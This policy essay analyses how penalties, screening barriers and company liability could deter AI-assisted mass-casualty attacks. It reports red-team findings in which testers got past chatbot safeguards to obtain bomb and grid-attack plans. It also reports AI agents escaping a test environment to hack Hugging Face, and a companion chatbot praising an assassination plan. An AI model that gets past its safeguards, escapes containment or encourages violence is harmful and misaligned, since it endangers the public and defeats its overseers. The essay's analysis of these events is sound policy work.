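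If the company showed every user a prominent warning, it might deter more of the sixty, but others would take precautions and become harder to catch. Secret monitoring would deter almost nobody but would catch more of the careless. A government that wants to prevent a single catastrophic attack might reasonably prefer to catch the careless, especially if the people who react to a warning are mostly those who could get help elsewhere.

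A warning could still help by driving attackers to worse tools. If the open-weight model gives poorer advice, an attacker who switches to it is more likely to fail. The benefit then comes from the attacker losing access to the better model, so it would apply even to someone who doesn't fear prison.

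## What would new criminal penalties for AI misuse add?

American and British courts can already impose life in prison for preparing a biological attack. These weapons offences don't depend on the attacker's tools, so planning an attack with a chatbot is the same crime as planning it with a textbook.

### Penalties that already exist

The main American offences are in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

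| Offence | Sentence if nobody dies | Sentence if somebody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Making, acquiring or possessing a biological weapon (section 175) | Anything from a fine to life | The same |
| Possessing a biological agent without a peaceful reason (section 175) | A fine or up to 10 years | The same |
| Making, acquiring or possessing the smallpox virus (section 175c) | 25 years to life; at least 30 years for using it or threatening to | Life |
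| Making, possessing or using a chemical weapon (section 229A) | A fine or any number of years | Death or life |
| Using a weapon of mass destruction (section 2332a) | Any number of years, or life | Death, life or any number of years |

Under section 175, an attempt or conspiracy carries the same penalty as the completed crime, except in cases of possession without a peaceful reason. The maximum sentence under that section is life in prison, but the U.S. Code also counts a biological weapon as a weapon of mass destruction, so a fatal attack can bring the death penalty.

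Section 175 of the U.S. Code, which covers biological weapons, already allows a life sentence but sets no minimum. A law requiring life for every AI-assisted biological attack would raise only the minimum. Judges would probably give the main attacker life with or without such a law. Minor participants' sentences would rise most, and prosecutors would have to charge them with a lesser offence to offer a shorter sentence in exchange for testimony.

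The smallpox offence has the most finely graded penalties, rising from 25 years to 30 to life. These steps follow Bentham's advice to leave offenders a reason not to do something worse, but some offenders may hardly notice the difference. Someone who gives each year in prison 0.8 times the weight of the year before would find 30 years about 0.3% worse than 25. With a weight of 0.99, the Italian estimate for well-educated prisoners, the difference is about 17%.

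Britain also punishes people for having dangerous information. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. The section's original text, *Collection of information* (2000), set a maximum sentence of ten years. Parliament later extended the offence to viewing such material online, and the maximum is now 15 years, according to the CPS, the public prosecutor for England and Wales.

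A saved chatbot answer would probably count as a record under section 58. Reading an answer from a model running on one's own computer, without saving it, might not be covered, because the section's provision on viewing applies only to material viewed over the internet.

Most other countries should have their own weapons offences, because UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to ban private individuals and groups from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from helping others to do so. But the resolution sets no minimum sentence, and some governments enforce it poorly. Where enforcement is poor, an attacker has less reason to fear arrest, however severe the legal penalty.

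### Proposals to punish AI-assisted crime more heavily

In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the US Deputy Attorney General, announced that federal prosecutors would seek longer sentences when AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. That July the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) asked the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines that federal judges consult, for a broader rule. The rule would recommend a heavier sentence for anyone who used AI to commit a crime, prepare for one or avoid arrest, however simple that use was.

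The department argued that AI can make crimes easier to commit, more harmful and harder to detect. The last reason reflects Bentham's argument that a punishment has to be heavier when it is less certain. In the same letter, the department asked the Commission to publicize any tougher penalties for drug trafficking, so that more people would hear about them and be deterred.

The Commission has not adopted an increase for using AI. In December 2025 it published a proposal in the Federal Register (2025) to revise its rules on sophisticated crimes. Under the draft, judges could treat an unusual use of "advanced or emerging technologies" as a sign of sophistication. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, objected that this seemed aimed at AI. WLF (2026) said the Commission should at least name AI and explain why using it makes a crime worse, even if the rule later became obsolete.

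The U.S. Sentencing Commission did not include this proposal among the seven amendments it adopted in April 2026, according to Criminal Legal News' *US Sentencing Commission 2026 Amendments to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*. Its *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) doesn't mention AI, though it leaves room for miscellaneous issues.

Congress could require the U.S. Sentencing Commission to provide for heavier penalties for AI misuse, as it did for certain drone crimes in a law of December 2025. The Commission voted for the drone change in August 2026, and it will take effect in March 2027 unless Congress objects (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026).

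A penalty as specific as a sentencing increase for AI-assisted biological attacks could go unused for decades or forever, whether or not it deterred anyone. In April 2026 the U.S. Sentencing Commission removed more than two dozen sentencing factors that judges rarely or never applied, some dating from 1987.

Congress has concentrated on fraud. The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), a bill in the House of Representatives, would raise the fines for AI-assisted mail, wire and bank fraud. The maximum prison terms would be the same as they already are without AI, at 20 years for mail or wire fraud and 30 years for bank fraud. The bill had not moved beyond its introduction by August 3, 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Bills on AI robocalls and on impersonating people to defraud others were at the same stage.

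One AI-related criminal law did pass, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which since May 2025 has made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It created a new offence instead of lengthening the sentence for an existing one.

### Whom might a longer sentence deter?

Lengthening sentences for crimes that use AI adds almost nothing to the punishment a mass killer faces, because one murder can already bring life in prison. It could matter more to someone who faces a short sentence. The US federal sentencing guidelines give each crime an offence level, and each level has a recommended range of sentences. For a first offender at level 12, a two-level increase raises the range from 10–16 months to 15–21 months, which raises the midpoint by 38%. At level 43, the highest, the same increase changes nothing because the recommended sentence is already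 life.

Some fraudsters might therefore respond to an AI penalty if they think the police could reach them. But they might just commit the same fraud without AI, which would still help if AI had made them more likely to succeed. If a person planning violence stops using a company's chatbot, however, there is one less place where someone might notice the plan.

A penalty for any use of AI in a crime would also become less selective as more products include AI. If a search engine, a phone's map and a word processor all use AI, almost every planned crime would qualify. The penalty would then raise sentences generally and give criminals little reason to avoid the uses of AI that make a crime more dangerous.

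New penalties may be most useful against people who help an attacker, but many of these helpers are already breaking the law. The chemical weapons offence in the U.S. Code covers anyone who knowingly helps another person commit it. The biological weapons offence, section 175, mentions assistance only to foreign states and organisations, but someone who deliberately helps a lone attacker get a biological weapon can face charges under the general law on aiding crimes.

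A gap remains for people who ignore warning signs without knowing of a plan. One example is a seller of stolen AI accounts who never asks why a buyer wants one for questions about pathogens. An offence of reckless assistance would threaten that seller with a serious penalty for helping an attack, perhaps for the first time. Introducing a penalty can deter more than increasing an existing one, as seems to have happened with Cuba's hijacking law. But a seller on an anonymous market may not expect anyone to trace the sale.

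### Why legislators may prefer severity anyway

Voters may want heavy sentences for violent crimes regardless of how well they deter. *When does the chance of getting caught matter?*, a University of Waterloo study, describes five experiments on how people choose punishments. For property crimes, participants recommended harsher punishment when the offender was more likely to get away, but they adjusted less than economic models such as Becker's prescribe.

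For crimes that caused bodily harm, people chose punishments mostly by how serious the harm was, and the chance of capture made no difference. Mass killing is an extreme case of bodily harm, so the public may demand the heaviest possible sentence even if potential attackers expect to escape it or die first.

That demand can be reasonable. Someone can think that a mass killer deserves life in prison without believing that the sentence will deter the next one. The problem arises when a legislature passes a longer sentence and counts it as protection. Legislators, whom the experiments did not study, also have a financial reason to choose harsher penalties. A new maximum sentence costs little to pass and may cost little for years if nobody commits the crime, while more detectives cost money every year.

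### Arresting people before they attack

Criminal law can also prevent an attack without deterring the attacker. If preparing an attack is a crime, the police can arrest someone months before anyone gets hurt, and prison stops that person from trying again for a while. The student in Texas whose order worried a chemical company in 2011 had not finished a bomb, but prosecutors could still convict him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction.

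British prosecutors can charge different offences depending on how advanced a plot is. Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 covers preparing terrorist acts and carries up to life in prison. The Crown Prosecution Service says it can apply to anything from a minor role to planning multiple murders, but prosecutors have to prove that the person specifically intended terrorism. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 doesn't require proof of a plan, so prosecutors can fall back on it when the police find dangerous material on someone's computer but can't show what they meant to do with it.

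The U.S. Code also lets the government act against the weapon itself. The Attorney General can request a warrant to seize a biological agent that has no apparent peaceful purpose. In an emergency, officials with probable cause can seize and destroy it without a warrant. The government can also ask a court to order someone to stop developing it. Seizing a weapon works even against an attacker who plans to die and is undeterred by prison.

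Prison protects the public only temporarily unless the sentence is life. Someone who serves five years for possessing dangerous material may be released into a world with much more capable AI models. But many people who wanted to kill at 20 will no longer want to at 25, especially if they were in a suicidal crisis when the police found them.

Preparatory offences could also cover AI more directly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. The police could then arrest someone before they had materials or a target. But security researchers bypass safeguards to find weaknesses, and many ordinary users do it out of curiosity. To avoid punishing them, the offence would have to require an intention to cause serious harm. In Britain, someone with that intention may already be guilty of preparing terrorism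 under section 5. The new offence would add more in the United States, which has no direct equivalent.

### Punishing people who would never have attacked

The earlier the police intervene, the less certain they can be that an attack would have happened. Suppose 1,000 people a year collect material that could help with a biological attack, and ten of them would go on to attempt one. If courts sentenced all 1,000 to three years in prison, 990 of those sentences would go to people who would never have attempted an attack.

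Many people might accept that if the danger were great enough. If each of the ten attackers had a 0.1% chance of killing a million people, they would cause 10,000 deaths on average. But if only one collector in 100,000 would attempt an attack, the average would be ten. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so a government could use the worst estimate to justify imprisoning almost anyone with suspicious reading habits.

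Section 58 includes a defence of reasonable excuse, which is meant to protect innocent people. Parliament has since specified that journalism and academic research can qualify, but a court may not accept curiosity alone as an excuse.

A ban on possession does the least harm when almost nobody has a good reason to own what it bans. Congress found that private individuals and companies have no legitimate reason to possess the smallpox virus without government authorization, so few innocent people risk the 25-year minimum sentence. Scientists still worried that the law's definition of the virus might cover related viruses they study, and the Justice Department issued an opinion in 2008 to reassure them. Information about biology is much harder to ban safely, because students, doctors and researchers need much of it.

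Investigations can do damage even when they don't lead to a conviction. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steven Kurtz, an American artist who used harmless bacteria in exhibitions, as a possible bioterrorist. A grand jury charged him with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, but not with a weapons offence. A judge dismissed the case in 2008.

Vague offences also deter legitimate researchers. A virologist with a career and a family may abandon a useful project because a lawyer can't promise that it is legal, while a suicidal attacker ignores the same law. Congress said that it did not intend the biological weapons law to restrict peaceful research, but scientists still have to consider how a prosecutor might read it. The harm from this caution is hard to measure because nobody knows how many vaccines researchers would otherwise have developed.

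### Crimes carried out through AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, and some agents can now hire people to do physical work. Krook describes a website, RentAHuman, where agents advertise such jobs. In February 2026 one agent posted a job for someone to meet its user outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Krook worries that an agent could organise a crime for which nobody is clearly responsible. The workers might not know what the job was for, the software can't legally have a guilty mind, and the user might not have asked for a crime.

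This gap matters less for catastrophic misuse than for crime in general. If a user asks for something lawful and the agent commits a crime unprompted, there may be nobody to convict, but the threat of prison could not have deterred a crime that nobody intended. If the user is anonymous, the police have to identify them, as they do with other anonymous crimes. And if a user tells a team of agents to kill people, the instruction makes the intention clear, however many agents and workers carry it out. Under existing law, someone who kills by tricking a courier into delivering a bomb is guilty of murder, and the courier is what lawyers call an innocent agent.

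Prosecutors would still have to prove what the user intended, and chat records can make that easy. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied that this was "very wise". He was carrying a loaded crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle that Christmas. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to nine years, although the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement had contributed to the crime.

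Intent is harder to prove if the user deletes the records or gives deliberately vague instructions. A defendant could claim that the agent misunderstood, or that an outsider had secretly given it different orders. A similar defence worked in 2003, when an English jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of an attack that disrupted the Port of Houston's computers. He said that hackers had taken control of his machine, though experts had found no trace of the program he blamed. This defence would be less convincing from someone who had also bought laboratory equipment and hidden it.

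AI agents may weaken deterrence more by replacing helpers who fear prison with workers who don't know they are helping a plot. In the earlier example, a plot with four helpers had a 24% chance of keeping all of them. If four unwitting workers each have a 5% chance of becoming suspicious enough to stop, the chance that all four continue is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers when a risk is common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. Users would then gain less from giving vague instructions, and some workers might refuse strange jobs from anonymous clients. But strict liability can't deter a worker who doesn't suspect anything is wrong, and it could send people to prison because an attacker fooled them.

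## Does the prospect of failure deter better than the prospect of punishment?

Someone who is willing to die in an attack usually still wants it to work. Deterrence by denial, which means convincing potential attackers that they are likely to fail, may therefore discourage them even if the threat of prison does not.

### Adding the chance of success

The simple version of Becker's model, B > p × S, leaves out the chance that the crime fails. That matters little for a burglar but a great deal for a biological attack, which can go wrong at many stages. Let q be the probability that the attack succeeds, B what the attacker gains if it does, and C the cost of preparing it in money and effort. The person attacks if

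q × B > p × S + C

*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes defensive measures as attempts to raise the cost of an attack (C in this formula) or limit its chance of success (q). The threat of punishment works through p and S instead.

The attacker who expects to die, from the earlier table, had a B of 10 and an expected punishment of 0.25. Suppose that preparing the attack is as unpleasant as half a year in prison, so C is 0.5. If q is 50%, the expected gain is 5, which is more than the 0.75 total of C and the expected punishment, so the person attacks. If better barriers reduce q to 4%, the expected gain falls to 0.4 and the person doesn't attack. This would hold even if the expected punishment were zero, because 0.4 is less than C alone.

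The prospect of failure can also make people fear prison again. A bomber may die if the bomb goes off, but will probably live to face trial if it doesn't. For anyone who dreads a trial, a lower chance of success (q) therefore comes with a higher chance of punishment (p).

Some people would still go ahead. A cult that expects to save the world might put B at 10,000, so a 4% chance of success would be enough to motivate it. Someone who wants attention may get it even from a failed attempt.

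But a barrier can stop these people without deterring them. Suppose 100 people would attack, each with a 2% chance of success, so that two attacks succeed on average. A law that deters half of them reduces the average to one. A barrier that halves each attacker's chance of success has the same effect, even if no attacker has heard of it. If half of them also give up because of the barrier, the average falls to 0.5.

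The main weakness of a barrier is that people can try again. Someone with a 10% chance of success each time has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Barriers therefore work much better when a failed attempt leads to an arrest.

### Do blocked attackers just do something else?

A blocked attacker may switch to another method or target, which is called displacement. The best-known evidence comes from *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993), which studied quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages rose. Fortifying embassies led to fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler said that attackers killed officials and soldiers outside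 the protected compounds instead.

According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, metal detectors reduced hijackings but not the total number of terrorist incidents, because terrorists switched one for one to other kinds of attack. If so, the detectors protected airline passengers, but terrorists harmed other people instead.

That is a serious objection, but we can't tell from quarterly totals whether the same people switched. New groups might have carried out the later kidnappings for their own reasons. The finding also concerns terrorists, whereas many of the hijackers Landes studied wanted to reach Cuba, and kidnapping a diplomat would not have helped them do that. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, cite a long tradition of crime research which found that displacement is far from inevitable and that protection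 sometimes benefits places nearby, as it did around some police hot spots.

Enders and Sandler also studied punishment, in the form of the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two laws in 1984 and the bombing of Libya in 1986. Unlike metal detectors, which at least changed what terrorists did, the policy had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

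To prevent a catastrophe, it may be enough to make attackers switch to less deadly weapons. Suppose ten people each have a 1% chance of killing a million people with a pathogen. Together, they would kill 100,000 people on average. If barriers led all ten to use guns or bombs instead, and each killed 50 people, the total would be 500. Those deaths would be terrible, but the expected toll would be 99.5% lower.

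The switch would increase the average number of deaths only if each pathogen had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of working. Some plotters may be that incompetent, as Aum Shinrikyo seems to have been with biology before it turned to sarin. A barrier that leads such a plotter to buy a gun instead could therefore increase deaths, though it would not make a catastrophe more likely.

It would be much worse if attackers switched to another way of causing a pandemic, so barriers are most useful where there are few substitutes. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, compares more than 200 places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets. It singles out synthetic DNA because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. But it ranks live pathogens as comparably important to protect, since someone who has one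 needs much less DNA.

### Do chatbots refuse?

An AI model that refuses to help should lower q for people who lack expertise. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) reported that 27 models, given requests based on real terrorist activity, refused completely 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began with a refusal and then answered. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

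Hadley (2026), the organisation's director, reports in *Guardrails Under Test* that the test covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and that each request was a single question with no follow-up. Hadley calls the results a lower bound because a persistent user might get more help.

But they aren't a lower bound on the help that a typical chatbot user would get. Only four of the 27 models were closed, meaning that people can use them only through the developer's service. Someone had deliberately removed the safeguards from two of the others. The test also measured what the models would output, not whether a reader could have carried out an attack.

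By October, Tech Against Terrorism had tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The July result counted responses, while the October result counted models, and a model could fail by giving one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. The two results therefore don't show that models had become worse.

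In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, ran more persistent, covert tests of four of the most popular chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, two produced plans for a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The testers triggered safeguards every time, and some platforms suspended accounts, but the testers got past these measures.

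GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible. It didn't carry them out, so we don't know how often a real attacker would succeed. The information wasn't new, and GAO thinks the chatbots' contribution was to assemble it within hours instead of weeks or months. That time saving lowers C more clearly than it raises q.

Company officials generally said they would keep improving safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Nobody has published a repeat of the test to show whether safety has improved.

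Neither of GAO's scenarios involved a pathogen, and companies may guard biology more carefully. Hadley notes that the American government's agreements to test models before release cover biological and chemical weapons, but not terrorism as a separate subject. But biological safeguards have also failed. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that an AI company hired the Stanford microbiologist David Relman to test an unreleased chatbot in 2025, and the chatbot gave him advice on planning a massacre.

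These tests show that refusals slow some attackers down but don't reliably stop a determined one. Refusals also do less good if open-weight models without safeguards are nearly as capable.

### Do DNA suppliers refuse?

An attacker who has all the advice they need may still have to buy DNA. Suppliers can check both the order and the customer, and many did so voluntarily for years. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, tested whether those checks would stop someone from obtaining DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. Of 38 suppliers, 36 filled the order.

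The buyer used a pseudonym and had no ties to influenza research. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that the FBI had approved the test and that everything the team and suppliers did was legal.

The test showed that voluntary checks could not keep this DNA from a suspicious customer, but not that the customer could have started a pandemic. The researchers never made the virus, which takes further skill, and they think it is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because people have some immunity from related strains. They also could not tell whether most suppliers had missed the sequence or had noticed it and shipped the order anyway. Several firms later said that they had noticed it, but that the order was legal and asking for authorization would lose them customers.

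IFP says experts hotly debated the study's methods, but that several unpublished studies, including one its authors worked on, also found screening inadequate. The original test is also getting old, because the practices it tested date from October 2023, according to a report carried by UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska.

Little seems to have changed at first. Several weeks after the police were due to speak to the suppliers, Edison and colleagues placed new orders with eight American firms, and all eight shipped them. However, firms serving French researchers adopted more screening after France publicized its legal controls on such DNA in 2024.

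The United States followed on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A government agency will test the suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

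But the policy doesn't cover customers without federal funding, and an attacker working at home is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone, though nothing requires them to. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) adds that the policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

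Barriers also burden innocent people, whereas a prison sentence mostly affects the guilty. The burden of screening DNA orders can be small. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. It also cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. That estimate depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody can measure, but screening costs so little that it could be worthwhile even if the estimate is far too high.

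### What attackers believe about the barriers

A barrier deters only people who expect it to work, because attackers act on their own estimate of q. In their hijacking study, Dugan and colleagues describe some airport measures as reducing the "perceived likelihood of success".

DNA screening can deter attackers even if they don't think every supplier screens. IFP compares it to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. The comparison is limited because LoJack made arrest more likely, and car thieves want to stay out of prison. An attacker who expects to die would worry only about the supplier refusing the order.

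IFP also worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model of an attacker who tries one supplier after another. Here is a simpler version with invented numbers. Screening catches 90% of dangerous orders at the suppliers that use it, half of those catches lead to an arrest, and the attacker keeps trying until they get the DNA or are arrested.

| Suppliers that screen | Attacker can't tell which ones screen | Attacker knows one that doesn't |
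|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% chance of getting the DNA | 100% |
| 80% | 44% chance of getting the DNA | 100% |

In the second row, 72% of orders are blocked and half of those blocks lead to an arrest, so an attacker who keeps trying until arrested has a 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.36), or about 44%, chance of eventually succeeding. If the attacker knows which supplier to use, the other suppliers' efforts make no difference.

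IFP therefore opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, even though a list would reward responsible firms. In November 2026, Sentinel Bio repeated the goal of keeping attackers uncertain when it restated its targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026).

Published tests create the same difficulty. Someone who reads that 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order, or that four chatbots produced attack plans, could conclude that an attack is easier than it is. Suppose ten people would attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and the publicity attracts another 40. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.5. But if the publicity also leads companies to fix the weakness, and the chance of success, q, falls to 0.1%, the expected number is 0.05.

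No one has shown that such headlines have caused an attack, and IFP knows of no biological weapon built with synthetic DNA. The harm from secrecy is clearer, because a company that can hide its failures has less reason to fix them. The eight American suppliers shipped the second order after a private warning was supposed to have reached them.

Researchers can reduce the danger without hiding the result. Edison and colleagues told suppliers what they had found, offered them a free screening system that could detect it, and waited more than 90 days before going public. GAO named the four chatbots but labelled their results A to D, so a reader can't tell which one produced which plan. Tech Against Terrorism named the models that performed best and worst, which puts more pressure on the developers but also shows attackers which models to try first.

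## Can penalties on companies do what penalties on attackers cannot?

A fine means nothing to someone who expects to die in an attack, but it matters to the AI developers, cloud providers and DNA suppliers whose products that person needs, because they want to make money and stay in business. These companies also have offices, bank accounts and records, so the authorities can usually find them and make them pay.

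A penalty on a company uses the threat of punishment to make the company act in ways that deny attackers what they need. If the threat of a fine makes a DNA supplier check its orders, an attacker who has never heard of the fine may still fail to get the DNA.

### Why a company might drop its safeguards

Safeguards cost a company money, but most of the benefit goes to the public. Anthropic trains its models to refuse to help with biological weapons and runs filters that detect and block such help. Amodei says the filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. At that rate, a company that spends $2 billion a year running its models would pay about $100 million for filters.

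Some of Anthropic's competitors have no such filters, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that nothing required companies to keep them. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by dropping its filters, though everyone would be safer if all the companies kept theirs. DNA suppliers that fear losing customers face similar pressure.

A penalty that applied to every company would stop careless competitors from undercutting careful ones. Anthropic would gain from such a rule because it already pays for filters, but Amodei could still be right that companies are tempted to go without them.

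### Making companies pay for the harm

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful by making them compensate victims. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes should buy any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose that without filters there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone uses the company's model to cause $1 trillion of harm, and that filters halve this chance. The filters then prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year and cost $100 million. A company that had to pay for the harm would keep the filters.

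Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was. This gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable, so a judge or jury has to decide which safeguards were reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

Either rule is weaker if victims can't prove which model the attacker used. If they could prove it only half the time, the company would expect to pay for only half the harm.

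### The judgment-proof problem

A company also can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay at most 1% of it, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one.

In the example, the filters halve a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion, which reduces the company's expected losses by only $5 million a year. Because the filters cost $100 million, the company would rather go without them. Strict liability alone would justify the filters only for a company worth at least $200 billion.

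Shavell found that a negligence rule suffers less from this problem. If courts regard filters as reasonable care, a company that keeps them owes nothing even after a disaster. The filters then remove the whole 0.1% chance of bankruptcy instead of half of it, so a company worth $100 billion would gain by paying for them.

Some AI developers are richer than that. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars, and the oil company BP survived costs of more than $60 billion after its 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. But most of a technology company's value comes from the profits investors expect it to make, and that value could disappear after a disaster. Even trillions of dollars might not cover the harm. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion.

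Liability can also push dangerous work into companies with few assets to lose. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) estimated that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large AI developer might likewise leave the riskiest products to a startup.

### Insurance, near misses and early fines

Governments could require AI developers to buy insurance. An insurer would pay for harm that a developer couldn't afford to cover, and would have a reason to charge careful developers less. Insurance of this kind seems to have reduced leaks from fuel tanks. In 1995 Michigan ended a state scheme that had covered the cost of leaks, so tank owners had to buy private insurance priced according to risk. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) estimated that this change reduced leaks by more than 20%.

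But insurers had records of thousands of leaks, and they have none of AI-assisted pandemics. They also couldn't pay for the worst cases. The broker Aon estimates that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $700 billion of capital at the end of 2024. And if an insurer can't tell whether a developer has kept its filters, insurance could make the developer less careful, because the insurer would pay for much of the harm.

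American nuclear law combines mandatory insurance with a limit on liability. The Price-Anderson Act requires $500 million of insurance for each nuclear site. If an accident costs more than that, all reactor operators contribute, which gives them a reason to worry about each other's safety. The industry's total liability is capped at about $16 billion, so the judgment-proof problem returns for any accident that costs more.

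The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for punitive damages when a company causes a smaller harm that could easily have been catastrophic. Suppose a certain kind of carelessness causes 1,000 accidents costing $10 million each for every $1 trillion disaster. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each accident would make companies pay for the disaster in advance.

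But nobody knows the real ratio of accidents to disasters. If it were 100,000 to one, the right addition would be only $10 million. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would limit them to about $90 million in this example, or 9% of what the calculation requires. A failed biological plot might be the clearest warning that a model is dangerous, but there may be no injured victim to sue.

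Regulators can fine a company for lacking safeguards before anyone is hurt, and the fine can be small enough for the company to pay. If a company saved $100 million by dropping its filters, a 50% chance of a $300 million fine would be enough to deter it.

Regulators must know which safeguards work, or a rule could force companies to pay for an obsolete filter while they neglect a better one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that laws should start by requiring transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

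### The rules in December 2026

American states have mostly followed that advice, and their fines are small. The EU's could be much larger.

| Law | Maximum fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; no fine made public |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
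| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2, 2026; none made public |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, including incidents that kill more than 50 people. Only California's attorney general can seek a fine for violations, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and private individuals have no right to sue under the law, according to the National Law Review. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

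The company in the example would save $1 million by switching off its filters for four days. If it had promised filters in its plan, dropping them would violate SB 53, but the law lets developers change their plans if they publish the new version and their reasons. The law is partly meant to gather evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which companies disclose how they manage risks and the government checks their claims.

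New York's fines were also ten times higher before an amendment (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The governor signed the final version in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Illinois followed in July with a law that requires risk plans and yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026)).

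Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $150 million. That is more than the filters in the example cost per year, but the company would still expect to save money by dropping them unless it thought the chance of the full fine was above two-thirds.

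So far, the Commission has asked companies for information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Since then it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, and campaigners want it to move on to inspections and fines, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports.

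California has sued an AI developer, but under laws older than SB 53. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a model without following its own safety plan. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

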